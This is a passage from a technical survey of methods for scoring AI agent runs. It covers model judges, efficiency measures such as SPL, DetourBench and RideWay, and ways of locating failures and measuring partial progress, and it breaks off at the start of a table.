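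If the agent's final answer is correct, the judge selects the smallest set of entries that supports it. The run's score is the size of this set divided by the total number of entries. For Run 2, keeping A, B, C and D gives 4/6 = 0.67. Run 3 failed, so it gets no score. The judge also checks whether each of the agent's thoughts follows from the evidence so far, and whether the agent finds a sensible alternative when a tool fails.

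TRACE doesn't look for a shorter route the agent could have taken with other tools. Like an exact search, it may leave out the fare rules. The message confirming the new flight doesn't depend on them, so a judge could class B as unnecessary and lower Run 2's score to 0.50.

To test the method, Kim and colleagues took runs from existing benchmarks and inserted unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and tool failures. On the main dataset, Claude Sonnet 4 classified steps as necessary or unnecessary with 94.6% accuracy using TRACE and 86.1% using the plain log. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 55.7% with the plain log to 70.5% with TRACE. On a second dataset, where the judge had to find the exact number of unnecessary steps, Llama again improved a lot, but the stronger models gained less than two points and Claude did slightly worse with TRACE.

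The accuracies on the main dataset are hard to interpret without knowing how common unnecessary steps are. If one step in five is unnecessary, a judge that labels every step necessary is 80% accurate.

Kim and colleagues also tested runs that solved the same task efficiently by different routes. These runs should all score close to 100. With Claude as the judge, TRACE gave an average score of 98.7 with a standard deviation of 1.3, while an earlier method, PIPA, gave 77.3 with a standard deviation of 10.0. This is good evidence that the order of calls doesn't affect TRACE scores much. But the runs differed only in order, so the test doesn't show how TRACE handles routes that use different tools.

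Efficiency scores can depend heavily on which model is the judge. When Llama-3.1-8B was the agent, its successful runs averaged 0.74 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 0.46 with o3-mini. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even when the method is the same.

On TRAJECT-Bench, He et al. asked Claude 4 to rate, out of ten, how well each run could solve the request, without showing it a reference. Its average ratings still follow exact match closely across models, which He et al. take as a sign that the judge is a good substitute for exact match. If so, the judge also shares exact match's main weakness. GPT5-mini's runs on hard requests averaged only 1.7 out of 10, although 38.0% of them ended in a correct answer.

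### How accurate are model judges on long runs?

Model judges agree well with people on narrow questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which checks whether agents follow written instructions for a skill, a judge agreed with people on about 96% of 941 decisions. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at least 0.90. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, agreement on individual criteria was 95.7% over 100 runs (κ = 0.89).

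A judge's accuracy on single items overstates its accuracy on whole runs, because small error rates add up when a verdict depends on many decisions. *SkillForgeBench* has 941 decisions across 50 tasks, or about 19 per task. If the judge and the human disagree on 3.5% of decisions, and the disagreements are independent, about half of the tasks contain at least one. But not every disagreement changes the verdict on a task, and the judge's strict scores, which require every item to be right, were close to the human ones.

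Questions that require the judge to follow the whole run are harder. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) had three people label 200 samples from coding agents and compared their majority vote with the answers of three model judges. The judges agreed strongly with the people on specific matters, such as which files the agent read. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because this meant tracking every action in a long log and working out the combined effect. Similarly, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that computer-use runs are hard to judge because they can last hundreds of steps and the meaning of each step depends on the earlier ones.

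Showing the judge less of the run avoids this problem but hides some faults. *trajectory-judge* (2026) inserts known faults into runs and records whether each one appears in the material the judge sees. In the flight change, an agent that skips the fare rules can send the same final message as one that reads them, and then no judge that sees only the message can tell the two runs apart.

FinTrace gives its judge the full run and a reference, but tells it that the agent need not follow the same path, which seems a reasonable compromise. Cao and colleagues' judge agreed closely with their experts (κ = 0.89), but the task was to pick the best of three runs, which may be easier than scoring one run alone.

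*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) collected 931 runs with human labels and tested six judging methods with five models. No method was best throughout, and according to the paper, misjudging 10–15% of runs can substantially change how agents rank.

Whether a judge's errors change the ranking of two agents depends on whether the errors favour one of them. Suppose agent X succeeds on 60% of tasks and agent Y on 55%. If the judge is wrong about 10% of each agent's successes and failures, it reports 58% and 54%, and the order is unchanged. But if its only mistake is to accept 15% of Y's failures because they are long and look thorough, Y's reported success rate rises to 62%, above X's 60%, although the judge was wrong about fewer than 7% of Y's runs. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests for this bias by adding pointless steps to a correct run and recording how often the judge prefers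 the longer version.

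## How can efficiency be scored without penalising necessary calls?

Matching scores depend on which calls a run makes, whereas most efficiency scores only compare the number of calls with the number the task requires. Some calls beyond that number are worth making, such as a last check that a flight still has seats, but counting calls doesn't distinguish them from wasted ones.

### Success weighted by path length

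Many efficiency scores for agents derive from one that Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended for robots that find their way through buildings. It is known as success weighted by path length, or SPL. Over N attempts,

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. The maximum in the denominator keeps the ratio from exceeding 1. For tool calls, ℓ becomes the required length and p the observed length.

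| Score | Run 1 (succeeds) | Run 2 (succeeds) | Run 3 (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required length / observed length, at most 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| The same, multiplied by success | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |

Without the success term, Run 3 would get full marks because it stopped before changing the booking. The same problem occurs in FinTrace, the financial benchmark. Cao and colleagues divide the number of turns in the reference by the number in the run and cap the result at 1, whether or not the answer is right. The weakest of their 13 models, Qwen-3.5-9B, scored a perfect 1.000 on this measure and on another for avoiding duplicate calls, although its F1 for choosing tools was only 0.109. The benchmark's overall score is the average of nine measures, so these two contribute 0.22 of the model's 0.41, slightly more than they contribute to the score of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model overall.

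Training had a similar effect. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on good runs, which raised its F1 from 0.22 to 0.58 but lowered its turn efficiency from 0.92 to about 0.86. Anyone choosing on efficiency alone would have kept the untrained model, which made only about two calls per question and often stopped early. The trained versions made five to seven.

Multiplying by success solves this problem but combines the success rate and the average efficiency of the successful runs into one number. SPL is the product of the two, which for the flight change is 2/3 × 0.83 = 0.56. Anderson and colleagues describe two agents with an SPL of 0.5. The first succeeds half the time and always takes the shortest path, and the second always succeeds but takes paths twice as long as necessary. Most customers would prefer the second agent, so it seems better to report success rate and efficiency separately.

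In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) list other faults of SPL, several of which also apply to tool calls. The most relevant is that the same detour lowers the score more when the shortest path is short. Two extra calls reduce the score to 0.67 on a task that requires four, but only to 0.95 on a task that requires 40. Batra and colleagues therefore advise against comparing SPL across sets of tasks whose shortest paths differ greatly in length.

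SPL is also noisy, because a run near the boundary between success and failure can score either 0 or close to 1. If an agent's efficiency is always 0.9 and it succeeds half the time, its SPL averages 0.45, with a standard error of 0.09 over 25 attempts. Finally, SPL measures distance, so a robot can turn on the spot without lowering its score. An agent can similarly put ten lookups into one script that counts as a single call, or request them all in one turn, which carries no extra penalty in FinTrace.

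### How DetourBench finds the shortest route

*DetourBench* (2026) contains tasks for which a program can compute the shortest sequence of tool calls, just as it can compute a robot's shortest path from a map. The main set has 25 tasks from fields such as software, medicine, banking and customs. In each task, the agent reads records and takes actions, some of which become available only after it has read certain other records or obtained a credential.

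The program describes the state of a task by the records the agent has read, the credentials it holds, and whether the task is open, solved or lost through an irreversible wrong decision. It searches outwards from the initial state, one call at a time, until it reaches a solved state, and then replays that sequence of calls to confirm that it works.

Searching over states is much faster than trying every sequence of calls. In the flight change, the sequences A B C and A C B leave the agent with the same information, so the program treats them as one state and explores it once. The largest search in DetourBench covered 13,541 states and took about a quarter of a second. The shortest routes range from 9 to 20 calls.

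DetourBench makes the evidence needed for a decision a precondition for reaching the goal, to keep its search for the shortest route from skipping steps that a careful agent should take, such as reading the fare rules. When DetourBench removed each step on the shortest routes in turn and reran the search, the goal became unreachable in 309 of 314 cases. This shows that the task's rules require those steps, but not that the information they return matters to the decision. DetourBench tested that on only four tasks, by changing facts in the records and confirming that the correct decision changed with them.

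DetourBench counts every request that reaches the environment as a call, including repeated, invalid and unavailable ones. Several requests in one response count separately, and a response with no request adds no calls. The efficiency of a successful run is the length of the shortest route divided by the number of calls. Failed runs get no efficiency score and are analysed separately.

Five models attempted each task three times, for 375 runs in total.

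| Model | Success rate | Efficiency of successful runs | Repeated or invalid calls in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 0.890 | 2.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 0.861 | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 0.803 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.0% | 0.806 | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.7% | 0.836 | 3.4% |

The call limit narrows the range of possible efficiency scores. Each run is limited to 1.5 times the number of calls in the shortest route, rounded up, so a task with a shortest route of nine calls allows 14. A successful run on that task therefore can't score below 9/14, or about 0.64. An agent that would have solved the task with twice as many calls as necessary counts as a failure, and nearly all the failed runs ran out of calls. Unnecessary calls therefore lower the success rate, and the most wasteful runs are excluded from the efficiency average.

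### Comparing agents that solve different tasks

GLM succeeded least often, but its successful runs were more efficient than DeepSeek's and Qwen's. This could mean that it plans better, or just that it failed the tasks where detours are common.

Suppose agents X and Y both solve an easy task in 10 calls when 8 would do, for an efficiency of 0.80. X also solves a hard task that Y fails, taking 20 calls when 12 would do, for an efficiency of 0.60. Averaged over the tasks each solved, X's efficiency is 0.70 and Y's is 0.80, so X scores lower only because it solved the hard task.

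The obvious remedy is to compare agents on the same tasks. On the 13 tasks that all five models solved at least once, GLM's efficiency was 0.851, compared with 0.829 for Qwen and 0.824 for DeepSeek. GLM still leads, but only by about half a call on a task whose shortest route is 14 calls.

Some selection bias remains even on these 13 tasks, because a model that solved a task once in three attempts contributes only that run, which had to be short enough to finish within the limit. Only the eight tasks that every model solved on all three attempts avoid this problem. On those, the gap between the most and least efficient model ranged from 0.074 to 0.190. It was widest on a task about checking software packages against a policy, which requires 15 calls. On that task, Claude averaged 17.0 calls and GLM 21.7, the most of any model. GLM's advantage over DeepSeek and Qwen therefore doesn't hold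 on every task, and the evidence that it is more efficient in general is weak.

The eight tasks show that agents with equal success rates can differ in efficiency, but not how common this is, because the designers mostly discarded tasks that every model solved with the same number of calls.

In TRACE, Kim and colleagues score efficiency as the share of an agent's gathered evidence that its answer needs. The same caution applies to this score, since it also covers only correct runs. Qwen-72B had the highest average efficiency of their nine agents (0.944), but it was less accurate overall than Claude Sonnet 4 (52.0% against 57.7%). Mistral-7B gave no correct answers, so it had no efficiency score.

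### Why an all-knowing route is a severe standard

The program that finds the shortest route has access to every record before it starts, while an agent has to open records to see what they contain. Suppose a task's shortest route has four calls, one of which opens the right record from five that look identical in a list. The list doesn't show which record is right, so even the best possible agent opens three on average. With no limit on calls, its average efficiency is 0.71. DetourBench's limit allows it six calls, so it fails two times in five.

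DetourBench's shortest routes include the evidence that a decision requires, so an agent doesn't lose marks for reading it. But on these routes the program always picks the right candidate first, so DetourBench doesn't claim that any particular extra call was unreasonable.

A second experiment in DetourBench uses 40 problems, each in two versions that are identical except that one includes a sentence telling the agent about a view of the relevant provisions as of a given date. The view is available in both versions, so the shortest route is the same. Across four models, removing the sentence lowered the success rate by 41 percentage points.

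To measure the effect on efficiency, the study compared only the 176 pairs of runs in which the same model solved both versions of a problem. Average efficiency fell from 0.763 with the sentence to 0.637 without it. This comparison is much stronger than the one between GLM and the other models, because the model, problem and shortest route are the same within each pair. The agents took more calls because they knew less about the environment. An efficiency score based on a route that assumes full knowledge of the environment therefore also measures how much information the task gives the agent about where to look.

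Anderson and colleagues knew that SPL is demanding. They expected 0.5 to be a good score in complex, unfamiliar buildings, and suggested measuring people's SPL on the same tasks to find out what is achievable.

### RideWay's reference counts and penalties

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, took their reference counts from people. The benchmark has 58 ride-hailing tasks in Chinese, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to find places, estimate fares and book trips. For each task, human annotators played the part of the agent with the same simulated customer. The median numbers of tool calls and of messages they sent to the customer became the reference, with averages of 7.5 calls and 9.1 messages across tasks. (The paper calls these messages turns, but a model response that only calls a tool doesn't count as one.)

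These references allow for the ordinary searching that people do, so they are less severe than an all-knowing route. They also aren't minimums. An agent that uses fewer calls than the annotators gets no bonus, and only calls and messages above the reference reduce its score:

Efficiency Utility = S × 0.884^(extra calls) × 0.783^(extra messages)

S is 1 if a panel of three model judges decides the run succeeded, and 0 otherwise. For the flight change, with a reference of four calls, Run 2 has two extra calls and scores 0.884² = 0.78. One extra message would have lowered its score by the same amount.

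Each extra call has the same effect whatever the length of the task, which removes the problem that Batra and colleagues describe. Two extra calls give a score of 0.78 whether the reference is 4 calls or 40. But if waste grows with the length of the task, this method penalises longer tasks more. An agent that makes one unnecessary call for every ten necessary ones scores 0.88 on a 10-call task and 0.61 on a 40-call task, while the ratio used in SPL is 0.91 on both. Which method is fairer depends on whether agents waste a fixed number of calls or a fixed share of them.

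Han and colleagues estimated the two penalties from people's preferences. They showed annotators two successful runs of the same task and asked which was more efficient. They gave each run a cost

C = 0.1235 × extra calls + 0.2448 × extra messages

and assumed that the probability of an annotator preferring run i to run j is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Cⱼ − Cᵢ)))

The two weights were fitted to 320 judgements on 44 tasks. For a successful run, the utility is exp(−C), so the weights determine the penalties in the formula above. A single extra call matters very little in this model, which predicts that people will prefer the run without it 53% of the time, and a run with ten fewer calls 77% of the time.

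Han and colleagues then tested the formula on the other 14 tasks, where annotators expressed a preference in 75 pairs.

| Pairs of runs | Number | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75 | 78.7% |
| Different number of extra messages | 53 | 90.6% |
| – difference of 1 to 3 | 12 | 58.3% |
| – difference of more than 3 | 41 | 100% |
| Different number of calls only | 22 | 50.0% |

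The formula predicts annotators' preferences well when one run bothers the customer much more than the other. When runs differ only in tool calls, it does no better than chance, because annotators preferred the run with more calls as often as the one with fewer.

The fitted weights add little predictive accuracy. Adding the extra calls and extra messages predicted 77.3% of preferences, one pair fewer than the fitted formula. Ranking runs by messages and using calls only to break ties predicted 80.0%. The test therefore supports counting messages, but it can't confirm that a message should count twice as much as a call.

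People evidently care about differences in tool calls that the number of calls doesn't capture. A second annotator judged 23 pairs of runs that differed only in their calls and agreed with the first on 78.3% of them. The formula agreed with the two annotators on only 52.2% and 60.9%. Han and colleagues suggest that the difference is whether an extra call protected what the customer wanted or wasted effort.

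Some of the benchmark's rankings are doubtful because the tool-call part of its Efficiency Utility score failed to predict what people prefer. MiMo had the highest success rate of 24 models across all 58 tasks, at 87.4%, but ranked tenth on Efficiency Utility on the 14 test tasks, mainly because it made extra tool calls.

### A useful check and a useless lookup

Two more runs of the flight change show how each measure treats the two kinds of extra call. Suppose the customer takes twenty minutes to choose flight 218. In one run, the agent repeats the search, confirms that the flight still has seats, and books it (A B C C D). In the other, the agent looks up the customer's loyalty status instead, then books the flight (A B C E D). Both runs succeed with five calls.

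| Measure | Check, A B C C D | Useless lookup, A B C E D |
|---|---|---|
| Required length / observed length | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RideWay's Efficiency Utility | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Share of calls that aren't exact repeats | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| CORE's efficiency, if every acceptable path has four calls | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Extra cost, if each lookup costs 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of calls that raised the chance of success | 0.80 or 1.00 | 0.80 |

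**Duplicate-call rates** rank the two runs in the wrong order. FinTrace's version is 1 minus the share of calls that exactly repeat an earlier call's tool and arguments. It penalises the check for being a repeat, but not the loyalty lookup, which is new. DetourBench's version counts invalid calls and valid repeats that leave the task's state unchanged. That is fair in DetourBench, where records don't change by themselves and a repeated call can't reveal anything new, but a repeated call to a live booking system can reveal a change.

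Duplicate rates also miss most waste. GLM's efficiency of 0.836 means that roughly one in six of its calls was beyond the shortest route, but only 3.4% of its calls were repeated or invalid. On the task about software packages, neither Claude nor GLM made any repeated or invalid calls, yet GLM averaged 4.7 more calls than Claude. It spent its extra calls on unrelated packages, fixes it had to reject and release details. Duplicate rates can help detect an agent stuck in a loop, but a low rate is weak evidence of efficiency.

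According to *DetourBench*, **CORE's efficiency score** is the length of the longest acceptable path that is no longer than the run, divided by the run's length. A five-call run that includes a second search as a check scores 5/5 if the list of acceptable paths includes a five-call path with that search. But a five-call run with a useless lookup in place of the second search then also scores 5/5, because the formula compares only lengths.

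An adaptive reference can even reward unnecessary calls. Suppose one acceptable path changes the booking in four calls, and the other cancels it and makes a new one in six. A run with five calls scores 4/5 = 0.80. If the agent adds another pointless call, the reference becomes six and the score rises to 1.00. The score is also undefined for a run shorter than every acceptable path. DetourBench avoids both problems by using one fixed minimum for each task.

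**Price-weighted cost** is useful when calls differ greatly in price. If a lookup costs 1 and a booking change costs 20, the cheapest solution to the flight change costs 23. An extra lookup raises this to 24, while an unnecessary second change raises it to 43. Counting calls would penalise both mistakes equally. Price weighting therefore adds only a small penalty for a low-priced lookup, even when the lookup is useless.

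CostBench, by Liu, Qian and colleagues, gives each basic tool a random price between 15 and 25, and adds tools that combine several steps at a price slightly different from the steps' total. It measures the gap between what the agent spent and the cheapest solution. Redundant calls account for much of this gap. On the shorter tasks, excluding runs with repeated or extra calls reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's average gap from 2.221 to 0.200. On the longest tasks, excluding them changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller gap than GPT-5 over all runs (0.127 against 0.311), but a larger one when these runs were excluded (0.116 against 0.029). The gap over all runs is closer to what a user would pay, while the gap without these runs shows how well an agent compares prices when it makes no redundant calls.

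The random prices make CostBench a good test of whether agents consider cost. They can't show whether a check is worth its price, because that depends on what could go wrong without the check. If one fare in twenty forbids changes and a mistaken change costs 200 euros, reading the fare rules saves 10 euros on average and is worthwhile at any price below that.

**Marginal tool utility** comes closest to measuring this. Iskandar and Gamez define the utility of call i as

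Δᵢ = P(task solved | calls 1 to i) − P(task solved | calls 1 to i − 1)

A call is useful if it raises the chance that the run succeeds (Δᵢ > 0), and tool efficiency is the share of a run's calls that are useful. The chance of success before and after each call could be estimated by continuing the run many times from each point. Iskandar and Gamez instead asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each call clearly raised the chance of success, which takes much less compute.

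This works for the loyalty lookup, which changes nothing. The check is harder to score because its usefulness depends on what it finds. If the flight is full, the check saves the booking. If seats remain, an agent that skipped the check would have succeeded anyway, so continuing the run many times would show no benefit. A judge might still count the confirmation as progress, so the table gives two scores. Checks usually find nothing wrong, so a strict judge would call most of them useless, even the sensible ones. The same is true of a log search that returns nothing, though it may still rule out a cause.

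Iskandar and Gamez tested which tools their fault-finding agents need by removing two sources, the team discussions and a record of planned work. Without them, GPT-5.3-Codex's tool efficiency rose from 0.359 to 0.720, and it solved nine of 25 tasks instead of eight. Yet the judge had classed 30 of the agent's calls to those sources as useful. This suggests that a judge can class a call as useful even when it isn't necessary, although 25 tasks are too few to rule out a modest loss in accuracy. The experiment didn't test whether an agent's checks are worthwhile.

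TRACE has a similar weakness, because a second search that confirms the first adds nothing to the smallest set of evidence behind the answer. Kim and colleagues' test with inserted steps shows that TRACE detects useless calls, but not that it avoids penalising useful checks.

### Building necessary checks into the task

Since none of these scores reliably separates a check from a useless lookup, the safest approach is to decide, before scoring any runs, which checks a task needs. If a careful agent should search again after a long wait, the required length is five calls. The run with the check then scores 1.00, and an agent that books without checking fails the task. DetourBench's preconditions work this way. The decision still rests on the task author's judgement, but readers can inspect it more easily than a judge's verdict on each call.

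Evaluators can also include runs in which the check changes the outcome. Suppose the chosen flight is full one time in five, and an agent that books it without checking then leaves the customer on a waiting list. Agent P always checks, moves the customer to flight 224 when necessary, and succeeds every time with five calls. Agent Q never checks and succeeds 80% of the time with four calls. A program that already knew which flights had seats would need only four calls. P's SPL is therefore 1.00 × 0.80 = 0.80, and Q's is 0.80 × 1.00 = 0.80. The agents have the same combined score, but their separate success rates and call counts show that P uses one more call per customer and Q fails one customer in five.

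## How can failures be located and compared across runs of different lengths?

Efficiency scores apply only to runs that succeed. For a failed run, evaluators usually want to know where it went wrong and how close it came to the goal. Both are harder to compare when one run ended after five calls and another after fifty, because the longer run has more chances for error and more steps to search.

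### First errors, decisive errors and the last recoverable point

Suppose that the customer in the flight change has to land by 18:00. Flight 218 arrives in time and flight 224 doesn't, and the fare allows only one change. One run fails like this:

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | finds the booking |
| 2 | searches for flights on 10 May, the wrong date |
| 3 | searches again for 9 May |
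| 4 | reads the fare rules |
| 5 | misreads the arrival times and recommends flight 224 |
| 6 | changes the booking to flight 224 |
| 7 | tells the customer that the change is complete |

The first error is the search at step 2, which does no harm because the agent corrects it immediately. The first error the agent never corrects is at step 5. The agent could still recheck the arrival times before acting, but the change at step 6 removes that possibility, so the last recoverable point is just before step 6.

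Researchers differ on which step to blame. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success, and they blame the earliest decisive error. They assume that the steps before the correction stay the same and that the later steps become correct too. Taken literally, their definition makes step 2 the one to blame, since a run that searches for the right date and makes no later mistakes will succeed. The same reasoning would make the first error decisive in almost any run. In practice, their annotators looked for the most serious mistake, which here is presumably step 5 or 6.

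*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a failure to the step at which it becomes inevitable, here step 6. It also considers who was responsible for catching errors, so if a second agent had to approve every booking change and approved this one, it would attribute the failure to the approval. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the first critical error that the run never corrects, here step 5, but notes that this doesn't prove the run could no longer have recovered.

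The fault in this run can therefore be at step 2, 5 or 6, depending on the definition, so accuracy figures from studies with different definitions aren't comparable.

### Why error counts depend on length

Suppose that an agent makes an error on 2% of its calls, independently of one another and whatever the task.

| Calls per run | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per call | 2% | 2% |
| Errors per run | 0.2 | 1.0 |
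| Runs with at least one error | 18% | 64% |
| Average position of the first error, in runs that have one | 5.3 | 21.4 |

The agent is equally reliable in both columns. It looks five times worse on the long tasks when measured by errors per run, but four times better on them when measured by the position of the first error, because short runs end before a late error can occur.

A fairer measure of the time to the first error divides the number of first errors by the calls that could have produced one:

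first-error rate = runs with an error / calls made up to and including the first error

In the error rate per call, a run without an error adds all its calls to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, much as a truncated run does in survival analysis. The rate is 2% for both lengths.

The error rate per call is also misleading when one error causes others. When an agent makes a mistake at call 4 and every later call depends on it, 40% of its calls are wrong if it stops at call 5, and 85% if it continues to call 20. Stopping early makes the agent look far more accurate, although the original mistake is the same.

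### Step labels in AgentProcessBench

In *AgentProcessBench*, human experts labelled all 8,509 steps of the benchmark's 1,000 runs. The runs come from five models that each attempted 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks. A step gets +1 if it is correct and helps, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, so a sensible search that finds nothing doesn't count as an error. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated subtask.

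The smallest of the five models, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. It often stopped early on difficult tasks, before its first mistake could lead to many more.

Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps (κ = 0.767). They could see labels suggested by three language models, which may have made their answers more alike. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. The suggestions may therefore have raised agreement a little, but the experts didn't just copy them, since each model's labels matched the final ones on only 67% to 72% of steps.

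The benchmark then tested how well 20 language models could reproduce the human labels. The table shows the results for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA contains harder research questions.

| | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per run, roughly | 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
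| Runs that succeeded | 64% | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Steps labelled correctly | 75.8% | 79.7% | 81.8% | 83.4% |
| Runs with the first error correctly identified | 70.4% | 65.2% | 64.0% | 63.6% |

As runs get longer, the model labels more of the steps correctly but identifies the first error less often. An evaluator who looked only at the third row would conclude that long runs are easier to diagnose.

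Run length probably doesn't fully explain the differences between benchmarks. Kimi K2.5 with extended reasoning identified the first error more often on τ²-bench (65.6%) than on GAIA (58.0%), although τ²-bench has longer runs. The model is also scored as correct when it finds no errors in an error-free run, which raises scores on HotpotQA, where most runs succeeded.

On HotpotQA and GAIA, the first error often came at step 1, frequently because of a badly formed tool call, while on τ²-bench it tended to come later. But a HotpotQA run has only about four steps, so its first error can't come late. The first-error rate would show whether agents actually go wrong sooner on HotpotQA.

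### Matching runs by state

Step numbers are a poor way to line up two runs, since the tenth step of one may correspond to the fourth step of another. Chung and colleagues compare runs by state instead. Their imitation websites record which page the agent is on and what information it has seen, so a program can find the last state that a successful and a failed run of the same task have in common. For example, Run 2 of the flight change begins with calls A C B, and Run 3 consists of calls A B C. Both agents have the same information after three calls, but Run 2 continues from there while Run 3 stops.

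Chung and colleagues sort these splits by whether the failed run took a wrong turn, continued when it should have finished, or finished too early. For every agent, the most common wrong turn was opening an item's page, usually the wrong one. When GPT-5.4 continued after it should have finished, 64% of its extra actions were opening more items, while for two of the smaller agents, 48% were moving between pages.

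The state records also show how far a failed run got. Three small agents had nearly equal success rates, but for different reasons.

| Agent | Completed the task | Had the correct item open before the final action | Completed the task once it was open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
| Fara | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| GUI-Owl | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% |

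GUI-Owl was the worst of the three at finding the item but the best at completing the task once it had found it. About 82% of Fara's failures and 61% of Claude's came from not having the correct item open.

These comparisons need no human labels and don't depend on run length the way step numbers do. However, Chung and colleagues call the split the decisive error, which is more than their evidence supports. An agent that opens the wrong item can usually go back, so the last state the runs share may come long before the last point at which the agent could recover.

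### Finding the faulty step in a log

Most systems don't record their state this completely, so someone has to find the fault by reading the log. Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, which took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

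Language models were much worse at finding the step that caused a failure than at finding the agent responsible. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On Magentic-One, a hand-built system with long logs, the best accuracy for the step was 8.8%.

These figures need a baseline because random guessing finds the faulty step 10% of the time in a run of 10 steps but only 2% of the time in a run of 50. An accuracy of 8.8% on long logs could therefore be better than 14.2% on short ones. For a set of runs with different lengths, the baseline is the average of 1/n across the runs, where n is the number of steps in each run. For one run of 10 steps and one of 50, this is 6%, whereas using the average length of 30 would give 3.3%.

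Accepting near misses raises the baseline, and by more in short runs. If the guess and the true step are both equally likely to be anywhere in the run, the chance that they are at most one step apart is

(3n − 2) / n²

which is 28% for 10 steps and 5.9% for 50. Pan and colleagues report that a model's choice of faulty step was within one step of the human choice in 80.0% of 150 runs. This is clearly better than chance, but readers need the run lengths to judge by how much. They also report 89.8% agreement on whether each step comes before or after the fault. An error of five steps gives 90% agreement in a run of 50 steps but only 50% in a run of 10, so that measure favours long runs.

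Length also affects some search methods more than others. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model to find the mistake in a log: it can read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose which half contains the mistake. If a model reading one step at a time wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has an 81% chance of reaching a mistake at step 5 without stopping too early, but only a 14% chance of reaching one at step 40. Halving takes three choices for a log of 8 steps and six for a log of 64. If each choice is right 75% of the time, the model finds the mistake in 42% of the 8-step logs and 18% of the 64-step logs.

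Chen and colleagues tested the same methods on their newer dataset, TraceElephant, which has 220 failures from three systems. Of the 44 failures from the coding agent SWE-agent, a model that read the whole log found the decisive step in 13, while one that read step by step found it in 3. SWE-agent's runs tend to be long, so false alarms may explain the difference.

TraceElephant mainly shows how much accuracy in locating failures depends on what the log contains. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. Giving the model the inputs and a description of the system raised its accuracy from 17% to 30% at identifying the faulty step and from 54% to 66% at identifying the responsible agent. Letting it also rerun the system from suspect steps helped in six more of the 220 cases. The human labels are also uncertain. Before discussion, the annotators' agreement on the step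 was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) responds to this uncertainty by collecting expert labels from several perspectives for 289 cases. It also questions datasets labeled entirely by automated pipelines. If experts often disagree about which step caused a failure, accepting several answers seems more honest than forcing them to choose one.

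### Measuring how far a failed run got

Evaluators can also measure partial progress without deciding which step to blame. Khanal and colleagues divide each task into three to six subtasks and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

partial credit = Σ wᵢsᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the run completed subtask i and 0 otherwise. In one task, an agent has to fix code that queries a database too often. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that completes only the first two gets 0.60, whether it made 10 calls or 40.

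Partial credit can distinguish agents by how well they do in the runs they fail. On tasks that take a person 30 to 120 minutes, DeepSeek V3 succeeded 84% of the time, with an average credit of 0.93 across all runs. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 39% of the time, with an average of 0.55. If every success earns full credit, the average credit in failed runs was (0.93 − 0.84)/0.16 = 0.56 for DeepSeek and (0.55 − 0.39)/0.61 = 0.26 for Llama.

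The weights are a matter of judgement. If the four calls in the flight-change task have equal weights, Run 3 scores 0.75 without changing the flight. If the change is worth 0.7 and each lookup 0.1, the same run scores 0.30.

*DetourBench* avoids weights by computing how many calls a failed run still needed. Let L be the length of the shortest route from the start, C the number of calls the agent made, and R the length of the shortest route to the goal from where it stopped. Then

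progress = 1 − R/L

excess = (C + R − L) / L

Run 3 has L = 4, C = 3 and R = 1, so its progress is 0.75. Its excess is 0 because the agent made no unnecessary calls before it stopped. If it had also looked up the loyalty status, progress would still be 0.75 but excess would be 0.25.

Once an agent makes an irreversible wrong decision, it has no remaining route to completing the task, so DetourBench gives the run no progress score and counts it separately. Six runs failed on a task about choosing a freight plan, which has a shortest route of 20 calls and a limit of 30.

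| Agent | Calls made | Calls still needed | Progress | Excess | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
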